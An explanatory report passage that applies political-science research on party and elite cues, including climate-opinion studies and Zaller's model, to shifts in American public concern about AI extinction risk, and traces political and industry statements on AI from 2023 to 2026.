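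By Zaller's rule, attentive supporters should move more than inattentive ones, but Slothuus and Bisgaard found few differences within each party's supporters, and those were small. The most likely reason is that nearly everyone heard the news, because the prime minister announced the end of early retirement in a New Year's speech. When attentive and inattentive supporters of a party receive a message equally, the rule predicts that they will move equally. The same voters might have responded far more unevenly to a position on AI risk, because most of them would never have heard about it.

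In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, an earlier analysis of the same Danish reversals using six survey waves, Slothuus and Petersen reported that opinion polarized along party lines. Other parties' voters did not change their views, so the polarization came from one side moving. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI could widen in the same way, so a widening gap alone cannot show that both parties' leaders influenced opinion.

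It is also unclear whether these results about policies apply to fears. The Danes were deciding which laws to support, whereas people who tell YouGov how worried they are about extinction are reporting a feeling, based partly on a belief about what may happen. Slothuus and Bisgaard cite their companion article as evidence that parties also shape how citizens interpret facts, which is closer to the case of AI. Their *Party over Pocketbook* examines an issue in which many people had a strong personal stake. Party cues moved opinion at least as much as in previous studies, but did not lead people to go against their own interest. Few voters see a personal interest in the debate over AI extinction that could limit their party's influence in this way, although someone who expects AI to take her job might be slow to accept her party's enthusiasm for it.

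### Experiments that tell everyone the cue

Most studies of cues are experiments in which researchers tell some people where a leader stands and tell others nothing. In the United States, Republican leaders usually take conservative positions, so it is hard to tell whether a Republican who agrees with one is loyal to the party or simply conservative. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) separated these explanations by testing cues from Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his presidential campaign. The issues included abortion, immigration, guns, health care and the minimum wage, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* Some respondents read that Trump supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour and then said whether they did too. Others read about a conservative position he had taken, and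 a control group answered without any mention of him.

The respondents most likely to accept Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative, were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty shapes opinion more than ideological principle does. If so, Republicans who distrust technology companies on principle could still become more supportive of rapid AI development after hearing that Trump favours it.

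The result for people with little knowledge differs from the worked example, in which inattentive Republicans move least, because Barber and Pope read the cue to everyone. That sets reception close to 1, so only acceptance varies. Zaller would expect low-knowledge respondents to accept the cue most readily, since they are least likely to notice that a higher minimum wage is a liberal idea. Outside the experiment, many of them would never learn of Trump's position. Likewise, an experiment on the Democrats in the worked example would find that 40% of the inattentive ones accept the Republican president's reassurance, while his actual speech would change the minds of only 8%.

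Self-described conservatives should have been well placed to resist a liberal proposal, but they followed Trump when he backed one. Either they did not know which proposals were liberal, or the predisposition that mattered was their attachment to a party or a leader. Barber and Pope favour the second explanation and doubt many people's claims to be conservative.

Experiments can also make parties look less influential than they are. Slothuus, in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, argues that participants often already know from the news where the parties stand, so the control group has had the cue too. This problem should be smaller for AI catastrophe than for taxes or abortion, because fewer participants know their party's position. In a separate article on framing, Slothuus recounts a complaint by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault that participants in most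 framing studies hear only one way of thinking about an issue, when in real debates they hear several. An experiment with a single reassuring message may therefore show a larger effect than the same message would have while scientists are on television warning of disaster.

### Arguments against a leader's cue

Partisans can respond to the content of a policy as well as to who supports it. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock ran two experiments that varied both what people learned about a policy and which party's leaders backed it. When people had information about the policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. Bullock added that people rarely have even a little of this information. Voters have even less of it when the subject is AI catastrophe.

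Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran a larger study to test whether people become less receptive to arguments when their party's leader disagrees. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), they gave 4,531 Americans messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leader's position changed their opinions, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people about as much with the contrary cue as without it, as though they added the two influences together.

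In Zaller's terms, a party leader's message gives people another consideration without making them reject the ones they already had. Suppose a scientist's argument raises concern among Republicans by 4 points and Trump's reassurance lowers it by 6. If these effects add together, Republicans who hear both become 2 points less concerned, compared with 6 points if they hear only Trump. If party loyalty instead makes them disregard the scientist, they become 6 points less concerned whether or not they hear the argument. Whether expert warnings still affected Republican opinion after the party's leaders began arguing for accelerating AI development depends on which account is closer to the truth.

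The evidence on this is mixed, because Guisinger and Saunders found that experts with no stated party had no significant effect where the parties were already far apart. But they tested only two such issues, compared with the 24 that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand used, and their respondents read a brief account of what experts think, which gives a sceptic less reason to change their mind than a developed argument does. On balance, the larger study is the better guide to how a sustained argument can change opinion. It is a weaker guide to the effect of headlines, which is how most people came across the warnings about AI.

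### Where opinion starts

The effect of a cue also depends heavily on the issue. Tappin, in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2023), reanalysed earlier research and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that differences between issues alone produce one-third to two-thirds as much variation as there is in results across published studies. An average effect from studies of taxes and health care is therefore a poor estimate of the effect for AI.

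Guisinger and Saunders offer one account of why the effect of cues differs by issue. In 2012 they asked about 2,000 people their nine foreign-policy questions. They used the control group, which received no expert view, to measure the gap between the parties and the share of people who did not already agree with the experts, including those who answered "don't know". In their account, cues can change opinion only if some people don't already agree, and a wide party gap limits who can persuade them.

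Cues can change opinion substantially when many people initially disagree with the experts and the parties are close together, as on China's currency policy. Experts opposed retaliating against China, and 68% of Republicans in the control group disagreed with them. That share was 21 points lower among Republicans who read that experts held this view, 24 points lower when the experts were Democrats and 25 points lower when they were Republicans, so the experts' party made almost no difference. On an airstrike against Iran's nuclear programme, where the parties started far apart, the only clear change was among Republicans who heard from Republican experts. Their opposition to the expert view fell by 14 points. On investment to make the military less dependent on fossil fuels, 78% of Democrats already agreed with the experts, so no version of the message had a significant effect on their agreement.

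AI catastrophe in 2023 looks most like one of the issues in between. In YouGov's first survey, 54% of adults were either unconcerned about extinction or unsure. Of the nine issues, the closest to this starting point was the proposal to shift the US military's focus to China. Slightly more than half of partisans did not share the expert view on it, and the parties differed by 18 points. A message from experts with no stated party raised agreement with the proposal by 7 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans. A reasonable guess is that scientists' warnings in 2023 could have effects of that size among people who heard them, rather than the 20-point shifts on China's currency. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured support for a policy and the AI polls measured worry.

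The starting distribution doesn't explain everything. More than 80% of respondents disagreed with or had no view on the experts' case for intervening in Syria, and the parties were close together, so all three messages should have worked. The messages had little effect, and when Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013, the effects were near zero. They suspect that people in both parties were weary of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he considers the receive-accept-sample model sound, but thinks his book underrated opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may struggle to put into words for a pollster. Long-standing unease about machines that outthink people could be such an opinion. If so, reassurance from politicians would have less effect than the worked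 example suggests.

Zaller's multiplication also rules out backlash, because a probability can't be negative and a message can at worst persuade nobody. Guisinger and Saunders nevertheless saw signs of backlash on two of their nine issues. The stronger case was a plan to limit greenhouse gases, which Democrats had favoured. When they read that Republican experts endorsed it, their support fell by 11 points, while Republican support rose by 11. If Democrats became more worried about AI after a Republican administration began to promote it, that could be backlash, or it could be ordinary cue-taking from Democratic leaders who were warning about AI. Both explanations predict the same poll result, so distinguishing them requires a record of what Democratic leaders were saying at the time and who heard them.

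## What climate opinion shows about elite cues

Researchers have compiled such a record for climate change, the closest precedent for AI catastrophe. Few people can assess either danger for themselves, and scientists described both before the parties took sides. According to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from about 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Scientists did not become less certain in those years, so something else must have lowered concern.

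*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared five possible causes of changes in climate opinion: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy and elite cues. It concluded that elite cues and the economy had the largest effects, but the evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests. Later research found that voters also react against the leaders of the party they oppose.

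### One index from 74 polls

No single pollster had asked about climate change often enough to compare public concern with events, so Brulle and his co-authors combined 74 national surveys from January 2002 to December 2010 into one measure of concern for each quarter, 36 in all. The surveys contained 14 different questions from six polling organizations and had 84,086 respondents, according to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate change* (2012).

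Simply averaging the polls would not have worked, for the same reason that the AI polls of 2026 do not form a trend. Two invented questions show the problem.

| Question | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a serious problem | 60% | not asked | 54% |
| I worry about it a great deal | 30% | 33% | not asked |
| Average of the questions asked | 45% | 33% | 54% |
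| Index, with quarter 1 set at 100 | 100 | 110 | 90 |

The average falls sharply and then rises sharply, but only because the pollsters asked a different question each quarter. Comparing each question with its own earlier result gives the opposite pattern. Worry first rose to a tenth above its starting level (33/30 = 1.1), then fell to a tenth below it (54/60 = 0.9). The political scientist James Stimson devised a method that makes such comparisons across many questions and gives more weight to questions whose results move with the rest. The method would be hard to use for AI at present, because it can't use a question that a pollster has asked only once, and few pollsters besides YouGov have repeated a question about extinction.

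The researchers' index corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, then climbed from early 2006 to a peak of about 53 in the third quarter of 2007. By the end of 2008 it was below 45. It rose again in the second quarter of 2009, then returned to its 2002 to 2005 level. The fall from the peak was at least 8 points, close to the 10-point fall in YouGov's series on extinction from AI.

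### Party leaders compared with other causes

The researchers then looked for events that rose and fell with the index. The table gives their measures and results, as described by Ohio State University and Brulle and Jenkins (2012) in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*.

| Possible cause | What the researchers measured | Estimated effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills, number of hearings | Largest: Democratic statements raised it and Republican votes lowered it |
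| Economy | GDP and unemployment | Second largest: it fell in the recession |
| War | Deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan | Lowered it |
| News | Amount of coverage | Raised it, but coverage mostly followed leaders and advocates |
| Advocacy | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Little, apart from a strong but brief rise after the film |
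| Science | Journal articles, popular science magazines, major reports | None from journals, slight from the others |
| Weather | Droughts, heat waves, floods and other extremes | None |

In simplified form, their model was

C = a + bD − cR + other causes + error

where C is concern in a given quarter, D is the number of Democratic statements calling for action, and R measures how often Republicans voted against environmental bills. The coefficients b and c estimate how far concern changes when D or R goes up by one and everything else in the model stays the same. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) reports that the whole analysis explained nearly 80% of the variance in concern, meaning that the squared gaps between the model's predictions and the actual index added up to only about a fifth of the index's total variation around its average.

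That is a close fit, but a model with many variables and few observations can fit well by chance. On average, k irrelevant variables will explain k/(n − 1) of the variance over n quarters. Ten such variables would therefore explain about 29% of the variance over 36 quarters, and possibly much more if they drifted slowly up or down, as unemployment and party voting do.

The measures of elite cues are also indirect. Few people read senators' press releases or follow House votes, so counts of these have to stand in for the messages that did reach the public. If conservative commentators attacked climate science in the same months that Republicans voted against climate bills, the estimated effect of the votes would include the commentators' influence.

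A check that Brulle and his co-authors describe in a note raises a more serious doubt. Concern may carry over from one quarter to the next, so they added the previous quarter's concern index to the model. Every other variable, including elite cues, then lost statistical significance. A hypothetical example covering five quarters shows how this can happen.

| Quarter | Democratic statements | Concern |
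|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 12 | 47 |
| 3 | 14 | 49 |
| 4 | 16 | 51 |
| 5 | 18 | 53 |

Concern here always equals the number of statements plus 35, and it also always equals the previous quarter's concern plus 2. The first pattern suggests that the politicians are driving concern, but the second means it could be rising by its own momentum, without any influence from them. No statistical technique can choose between these explanations from these five quarters.

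The researchers left the previous quarter's index out of their published models. They cited the political scientist Christopher Achen, who had argued that such a term can wrongly absorb the effects of other variables when those variables follow trends. They also found that the index tended to return to a stable average, and argued that adding the term would bias the estimates in that case. This defence is reasonable and explains how the check could have hidden a real effect of elite cues, but it doesn't show that such an effect existed.

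Sudden changes are more informative than trends. In the second quarter of 2009, Democrats in Congress issued a burst of statements as the House debated and passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act. Public concern about climate change rose that quarter and soon fell again when the burst ended. Momentum alone poorly explains such a short rise, although one episode is weak evidence for a general rule.

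### Leaders and the news

Most people hear politicians through the news, so an analysis that treats news coverage and elite cues as competing explanations can underestimate the effect of the cues. Suppose politicians make ten extra statements in a quarter. The statements lead to 20 extra news stories, which raise concern by 2 points, and they raise it by another point through other channels, such as campaign emails. Their total effect is 3 points, but a researcher who compared only quarters with equal coverage would find just 1 point and might credit journalists with the other 2.

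In 2017, Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle jointly estimated how leaders influence news coverage and how coverage influences public concern, using data up to the end of 2013. They scored press releases and editorials as 1 if they supported climate science or climate action and 0 if they opposed it. Coverage had an important influence on concern, but elite cues and the economy largely determined the coverage. Leaders therefore appear to influence concern partly by making news. However, Carmichael and Brulle assumed that leaders influence coverage rather than the reverse. Their model would fit just as well in some cases where journalists took up climate change first and politicians responded.

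Carmichael and Brulle had 52 quarters of data and warned that their full model was probably overfitted, with so many variables that it might be describing chance patterns in those years. Their finding that extreme weather affected concern supports this warning, because the 2012 study found no such effect. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) analysed the parties separately from 2001 to 2014 and found that extreme weather did not increase concern among either Democrats or Republicans. The results on elite cues are more reassuring, because the cues mattered in both studies that included them, although those studies share many of the same years and a similar index.

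The importance of news coverage also suggests how concern can fade even when no one reassures the public. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, a Journalist's Resource summary for reporters, quotes the 2012 study's finding that the effects of communication were "short lived". Concern was high only while coverage was heavy and politicians were calling the problem serious, and it fell rapidly when both subsided. Gore's film came out in May 2006 and raised concern over the following year, so part of the decline from late 2007 could be its influence wearing off.

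### Republicans who reacted to Democrats

A national index can't show whose concern changed. In *Party cues in the news*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism about climate science, including among Republicans. They built quarterly series for 2001 to 2014 and annual ones from 1986. They used automated text analysis to measure party cues in news stories rather than counting press releases, which is closer to what voters were likely to hear. Scepticism was more strongly associated with Democratic cues than with Republican ones. Merkley and Stecula explain this as a backlash, in which Democratic leaders who spoke up for climate action made Republicans more sceptical.

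This seems to contradict Brulle and his co-authors, who found that Democratic statements raised concern, but both findings can be right. If Democrats, Republicans and independents were equally numerous, and Democratic speeches raised concern by 8 points among Democrats and 2 among independents but lowered it by 4 among Republicans, national concern would rise by 2 points. The outcomes also differ, since a person can accept that the climate is warming without worrying about it.

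Backlash requires a change to Zaller's model. One simple amendment is

change in share worried = P(reception) × (U × A − W × B)

where U is the share of a group who are unworried, A is the chance that an unworried person who hears a warning accepts it, W is the share who are already worried, and B is the chance that a worried person who hears the warning reacts against it and stops worrying. Zaller's original model sets B at zero.

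In a hypothetical case, half of both attentive and inattentive Republicans are worried about a risk when a Democratic senator warns about it. The warning reaches 90% of the attentive group, where it persuades 5% of the unworried people who hear it and leads 15% of the worried people who hear it to stop worrying. Worry in this group falls by 4.5 percentage points (0.9 × (0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.15) = −0.045). The warning reaches only 20% of the inattentive group, but it persuades 40% of the unworried people who hear it and leads only 2% of the worried to stop worrying, so worry rises by 3.8 points. Backlash should therefore be strongest among people who follow politics closely enough to know which party the senator belongs to.

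On this account, warnings from Democrats could make Republicans less worried, even if Republican leaders did nothing to reassure them. A search for reassuring speeches by Republicans would then miss the cause.

But Democratic cues and Republican opinion could be linked without any backlash, because Republicans may be following their own party. News stories often quote a Democrat and then a Republican who disagrees, so Republican readers may be following the Republican. They may also infer from a Democrat's enthusiasm that their own leaders are opposed, and adopt that position without feeling any hostility to the Democrat.

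To test causation more directly, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers can choose which cue each participant sees, which lets them separate one party's cue from the other party's reply. Merkley and Stecula interpret the polls and the experiment together as evidence that people take cues from parties they oppose. However, the participants weren't a random sample of Americans. They had also lived through decades of partisan argument about the climate, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted before the parties divided.

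Carmichael and his co-authors found a similar pattern in 54 quarters of data. Republicans became less concerned about climate change when liberal media covered it more, which they call a boomerang effect. They analysed changes from one quarter to the next rather than levels, which reduces the risk of mistaking two unrelated trends for cause and effect. They did not include politicians' statements as a separate cause, so Republicans may have been reacting to the Democrats in the coverage or to the outlets themselves. The release of scientific information raised concern among Democrats but did not affect Republicans' concern. If AI became as partisan as climate change, new warnings from nonpartisan scientists might widen the gap between the parties.

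### Recession and politics

Climate concern fell in the years when the economy contracted, so the recession could be the real cause. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University told Live Science in *Science of Disbelief* that the media abruptly stopped talking about climate change during the 2008 recession, just as the conservative Tea Party movement was gaining power among Republicans. Because the recession, the drop in coverage and the Tea Party's rise happened together, their effects are hard to separate using a single national series.

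The timing of the decline helps a little in separating the effect of elite cues from that of the economy. Brulle and Jenkins report that concern had begun to fall by late 2007, after Republicans had stepped up their attacks on the idea that climate change is serious and well before the financial collapse in the autumn of 2008. The collapse therefore can't have started the decline, though a weakening economy could have contributed to it from early on.

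Matto Mildenberger and Leiserowitz ran a better test, using a panel of 1,043 Americans surveyed in October 2008 and again in 2011. The recession hit some people and places much harder than others, so if it had reduced belief in climate change, belief should have fallen most among those it hurt most. They measured hardship using people's own reports, local employment and house prices. They also compared each person's 2011 answers with their 2008 answers, so fixed differences between people, such as upbringing, could not distort the result.

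They found little evidence that people whose finances or local economies had suffered more became less likely to believe in climate change or to want action on it. NCEL, a network of environmentally minded state legislators, reports that changes in belief instead correlated strongly with changes in the environmental voting record of each person's representative in Congress. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that hardship crowded out concern for the climate. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal had supported that view in 2012 with evidence that concern declined when unemployment rose.

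The panel can't rule out every effect of the recession. People who kept their jobs also watched the news about banks failing, and comparing people who were hit harder with people who were hit less hard cannot detect a change in mood that affected everyone equally. The first interviews took place in October 2008, when the financial crisis was already under way and concern had been falling for a year. Only 1,043 of the 2,164 people who completed the first survey were in the final panel, although the researchers report that their results held when they allowed for this loss.

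The political result has its own weakness, because voters choose their representatives. Republicans won many House seats from Democrats in 2010. If a district's voters had become more conservative and more sceptical about climate change, they might have elected a Republican with a much worse environmental record than the Democrat he replaced. Public belief in climate change and the representative's environmental record would then fall together, even though the voters had changed first.

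Politicians may also follow voters, even when their seats are safe. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argues that Republican politicians have become insulated from majority national opinion, since few districts are competitive and opposing climate policies rarely loses them an election. That makes it less likely that they voted against climate bills because national concern had fallen. But they still answer to their own party's voters, who choose the candidates in primaries and could have pushed them towards scepticism. The Danish surveys from just before and after a party reversed its position are better evidence that voters follow leaders.

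### What could carry over to AI

The climate evidence makes it plausible that public concern about a remote technical danger can rise or fall by about 10 points within a few years while the scientific consensus hardly changes. It also shows why a test on AI should count both warnings and reassurances from both parties. The finding that best applies to AI may be that leaders need news coverage to reach the public. Most people will not hear a speech about AI extinction unless journalists report it, and concern may subside when journalists lose interest.

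Backlash probably applies less to the early years of AI. People can react against an opposing party's position only if they know what it is, and learning it took time even for climate change. Carmichael and his co-authors cite a 1989 Gallup poll in which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. The gap between the parties was 27 points in 2001, 42 in 2010 and 44 in 2016. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to sort themselves by party only as they acquired information and became familiar with elite cues.

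In August 2023, similar shares of both parties saw AI as a possible threat to human existence, so opinion on AI looked much more like climate opinion in 1989 than in 2008. The large partisan effects in the climate studies come mostly from after 2001, when the gap between the parties was already wide. Those effects help show what could happen to opinion on AI if it became a settled party issue, but they are a poor guide to how voters first responded to the extinction warnings.

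Another difference is that the 2012 study measured cues from members of Congress, whereas technology executives made many of the best-known statements about AI. Climate change also had an organized opposition. Carmichael and his co-authors cite research on a movement that used conservative media to spread doubt about climate science among an audience receptive to such doubt. Where no comparable campaign exists, an occasional dismissive remark from a politician should have less effect than the climate results imply.

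It is also uncertain whether leaders can change people's fear of extinction. The political scientist Michael Tesler compared conservatives' doubts about global warming and evolution. Conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about global warming, but following the news made no difference to what they believed about evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Beliefs about evolution probably come more from religion and upbringing than from politicians. If fear of AI comes from similar sources, it should vary little with how closely people follow the news, and a change in what politicians in Washington say should barely affect it.

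## How political and industry signals about AI changed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies, several of the field's best-known scientists and the US government publicly warned that AI could do catastrophic harm. By the spring of 2025, the White House and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were arguing for faster AI development. Other politicians and executives kept warning, and a few of those who had argued for speed later moved back toward caution, including Altman, who agreed in September 2026 that the industry had to control its pace.

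### The warnings of 2023

The first extinction-risk statement to draw wide attention was an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. They also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. Thousands of people signed, many of them researchers, but Good Morning America (2023) put Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak at the front of its headline. Much of the audience would have taken the letter as a warning from technology executives. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt his motives.

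Even in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee, it was a senator who brought up extinction. According to Tech Brew (2023), the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the 16 May hearing by playing an AI-generated imitation of his own voice. Blumenthal later reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Only after Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, objected that Altman had still not named his worst fear did Altman say, in general terms, that the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

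Two weeks later Altman signed a more explicit statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The one-sentence statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, but voters could not learn from it what any of the signatories wanted the government to do.

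Governments followed in the autumn, in milder terms. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies building the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The requirement was aimed at models that could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control, but the order gave at least as much space to discrimination, fraud and privacy. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Vice President Kamala Harris, who attended, argued in a speech in London that people should also count present harms as existential, such as an elderly man losing his health care because of a faulty algorithm. A Democrat who followed her lead might have become more worried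 about AI without becoming more worried about extinction.

These senders came close to the elite agreement that produces a mainstream effect in Zaller's model, but they had prominent opponents. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that AI would save the world, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, regularly dismissed fears of extinction. Neither man spoke for a political party, and the senior Republican at Altman's hearing, Josh Hawley of Missouri, was as suspicious of the AI companies as Blumenthal.

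### Mixed signals in 2024

The parties began to differ in 2024. In July Republicans adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. But in February Donald Trump had told Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, citing fake videos of himself. Democrats disagreed among themselves over regulation. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September. Musk had supported the bill, and OpenAI had opposed it.

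Warnings about extinction continued, but from less powerful people. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. By then, company leaders were talking more about benefits. Altman published an essay in September about the prosperity AI would bring, and in October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a much longer one about how it might defeat most diseases.

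### The White House turns to speed

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third meeting in a series that began at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Summit. Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject named in the first summit's title.

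Vance's speech, as transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), is 2,364 words long and contains the word "safety" five times. He used it once to name the subject he did not intend to discuss, and once to say that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He used it twice more in a passage about large companies that ask for safety regulations. He thought governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. Near the end, he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

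Vance never mentioned the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. The only fear he directly tried to allay was about work, when he promised that AI would never replace human beings. Anyone who took a cue from him on catastrophe would have had to infer that the danger was not worth dwelling on and that executives who warned of it might be protecting their market share. A speech like this could still lower concern by changing the subject, as in Carl's case, but less reliably than a flat denial of the danger.

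Vance's immediate audience was foreign leaders and technology executives, so most Americans could have learned of the speech only from the news. The Associated Press report by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, carried his promise to cut red tape in its headline. Deseret News (2025) reported that he had refused to sign the summit's final statement. Both outlets treated the speech mainly as a story about regulation. Vance sounded less sure of himself when he had more time to speak. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill everyone, and that he did not know whether the United States could afford to pause if China did not.

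The administration's policy followed on 23 July, in an AI Action Plan with a subtitle about winning a race. Most of its measures aim to remove regulations, build data centers and power plants, and sell American AI abroad. The plan also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of whether the strongest models could help someone build weapons. Voters who heard the president's speeches about the plan would mostly have heard about the race, though the full document suggests that the government also takes some severe risks seriously.

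### Altman's two testimonies

The mix of public statements can change simply because new people start talking, so it helps to compare statements by the same person. Sam Altman spoke to the Senate in 2023 and again on 8 May 2025, in the same job. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S. in AI race*, called the contrast between the two hearings stark. Altman spoke of AI safety dozens of times at the first and hardly at all at the second.

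| Subject | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Significant harm from the technology itself | An authoritarian country's AI prevailing over America's |
| Approval before release | A new agency should license the most powerful models | Compulsory vetting would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Government standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape | Not needed from the government's standards institute, though they "can be helpful" |
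| Outside checks | Independent audits | OpenAI's own attempts to make its models misbehave |
| Regulation in general | "Critical" to reducing the risks | Should be "sensible" and not "slow us down" |
| Other countries | Coordinate with them on safety | Help them build data centers for American-led AI |

The reversal is clearest on approval before release. *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023) reported that Altman proposed having a US or global agency issue licenses and revoke them if necessary. In 2025, he responded to proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them to the public, a less strict requirement than his own, by calling them "disastrous", according to *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

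Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft each said yes, while Altman said he didn't think so, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Altman's prepared text, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), includes three sentences on risk. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across many fields, would not reach its potential "unless it's safe", that it would create new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tests its models relentlessly. He then predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term. He had grown more certain that very powerful AI was close, but said less about the harm it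 might do.

Part of the difference comes from the occasion, as Goldman also acknowledges. Blumenthal's subcommittee had met to discuss rules for AI, whereas Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the 2025 hearing to discuss beating China. Altman's message was also mixed in both years. In 2023, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he told senators that AI could improve nearly every aspect of life as well as create "serious risks". In 2025, he accepted that there had to be some guardrails and agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that the riskiest uses should face the strictest rules. None of this explains why he dropped the license proposal, since Cruz's hearing would have been an obvious place to defend it.

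The Democrats at that hearing did not make an opposing case for caution. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that she was "all for winning" and wanted standards partly so that the industry could go faster. Klobuchar quoted a columnist who could not tell whether AI was leading to heaven or hell, but her examples of harm were scams and sexual images of teenagers. Cruz attacked Biden's order for treating AI as dangerous. The parties disagreed about regulation, but both wanted the industry to move fast, and nobody made extinction the issue. On this evidence, the signals from Congress in May 2025 looked more like both parties moving away from the subject of catastrophic risk than like a split between worried Democrats and reassuring Republicans.

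### Warnings that continued through 2025

Republicans in Congress did not always follow the White House on AI. The party's large 2025 budget bill came to the Senate with a provision to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the industry wanted and Cruz championed. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, was mainly defending state laws that protect children and musicians, and others objected to the federal government overruling the states. The vote is therefore weak evidence that senators feared catastrophe, but it would have shown Republican voters who heard about it that their party's senators did not want to leave AI companies unregulated.

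Hawley's warnings were more directly relevant to AI catastrophe. In September 2025 he told a conference of national conservatives that the ambition to transcend human nature through technology was incompatible with American ideals. That month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including for loss of control. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, regularly attacked the industry on his podcast. In October he, Hinton and Bengio signed a new Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Some of Trump's most committed supporters see Bannon as an in-party source at least as much as they do Vance.

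On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took up the subject late in the year. He discussed it with Hinton at a public event in November, called for a moratorium on new data centers in December, and has since proposed a bill on superintelligence. Sanders treats the loss of human control as one danger among several, along with mass unemployment and the power of the billionaires who own AI companies. His supporters may have become more hostile to AI for any of these reasons.

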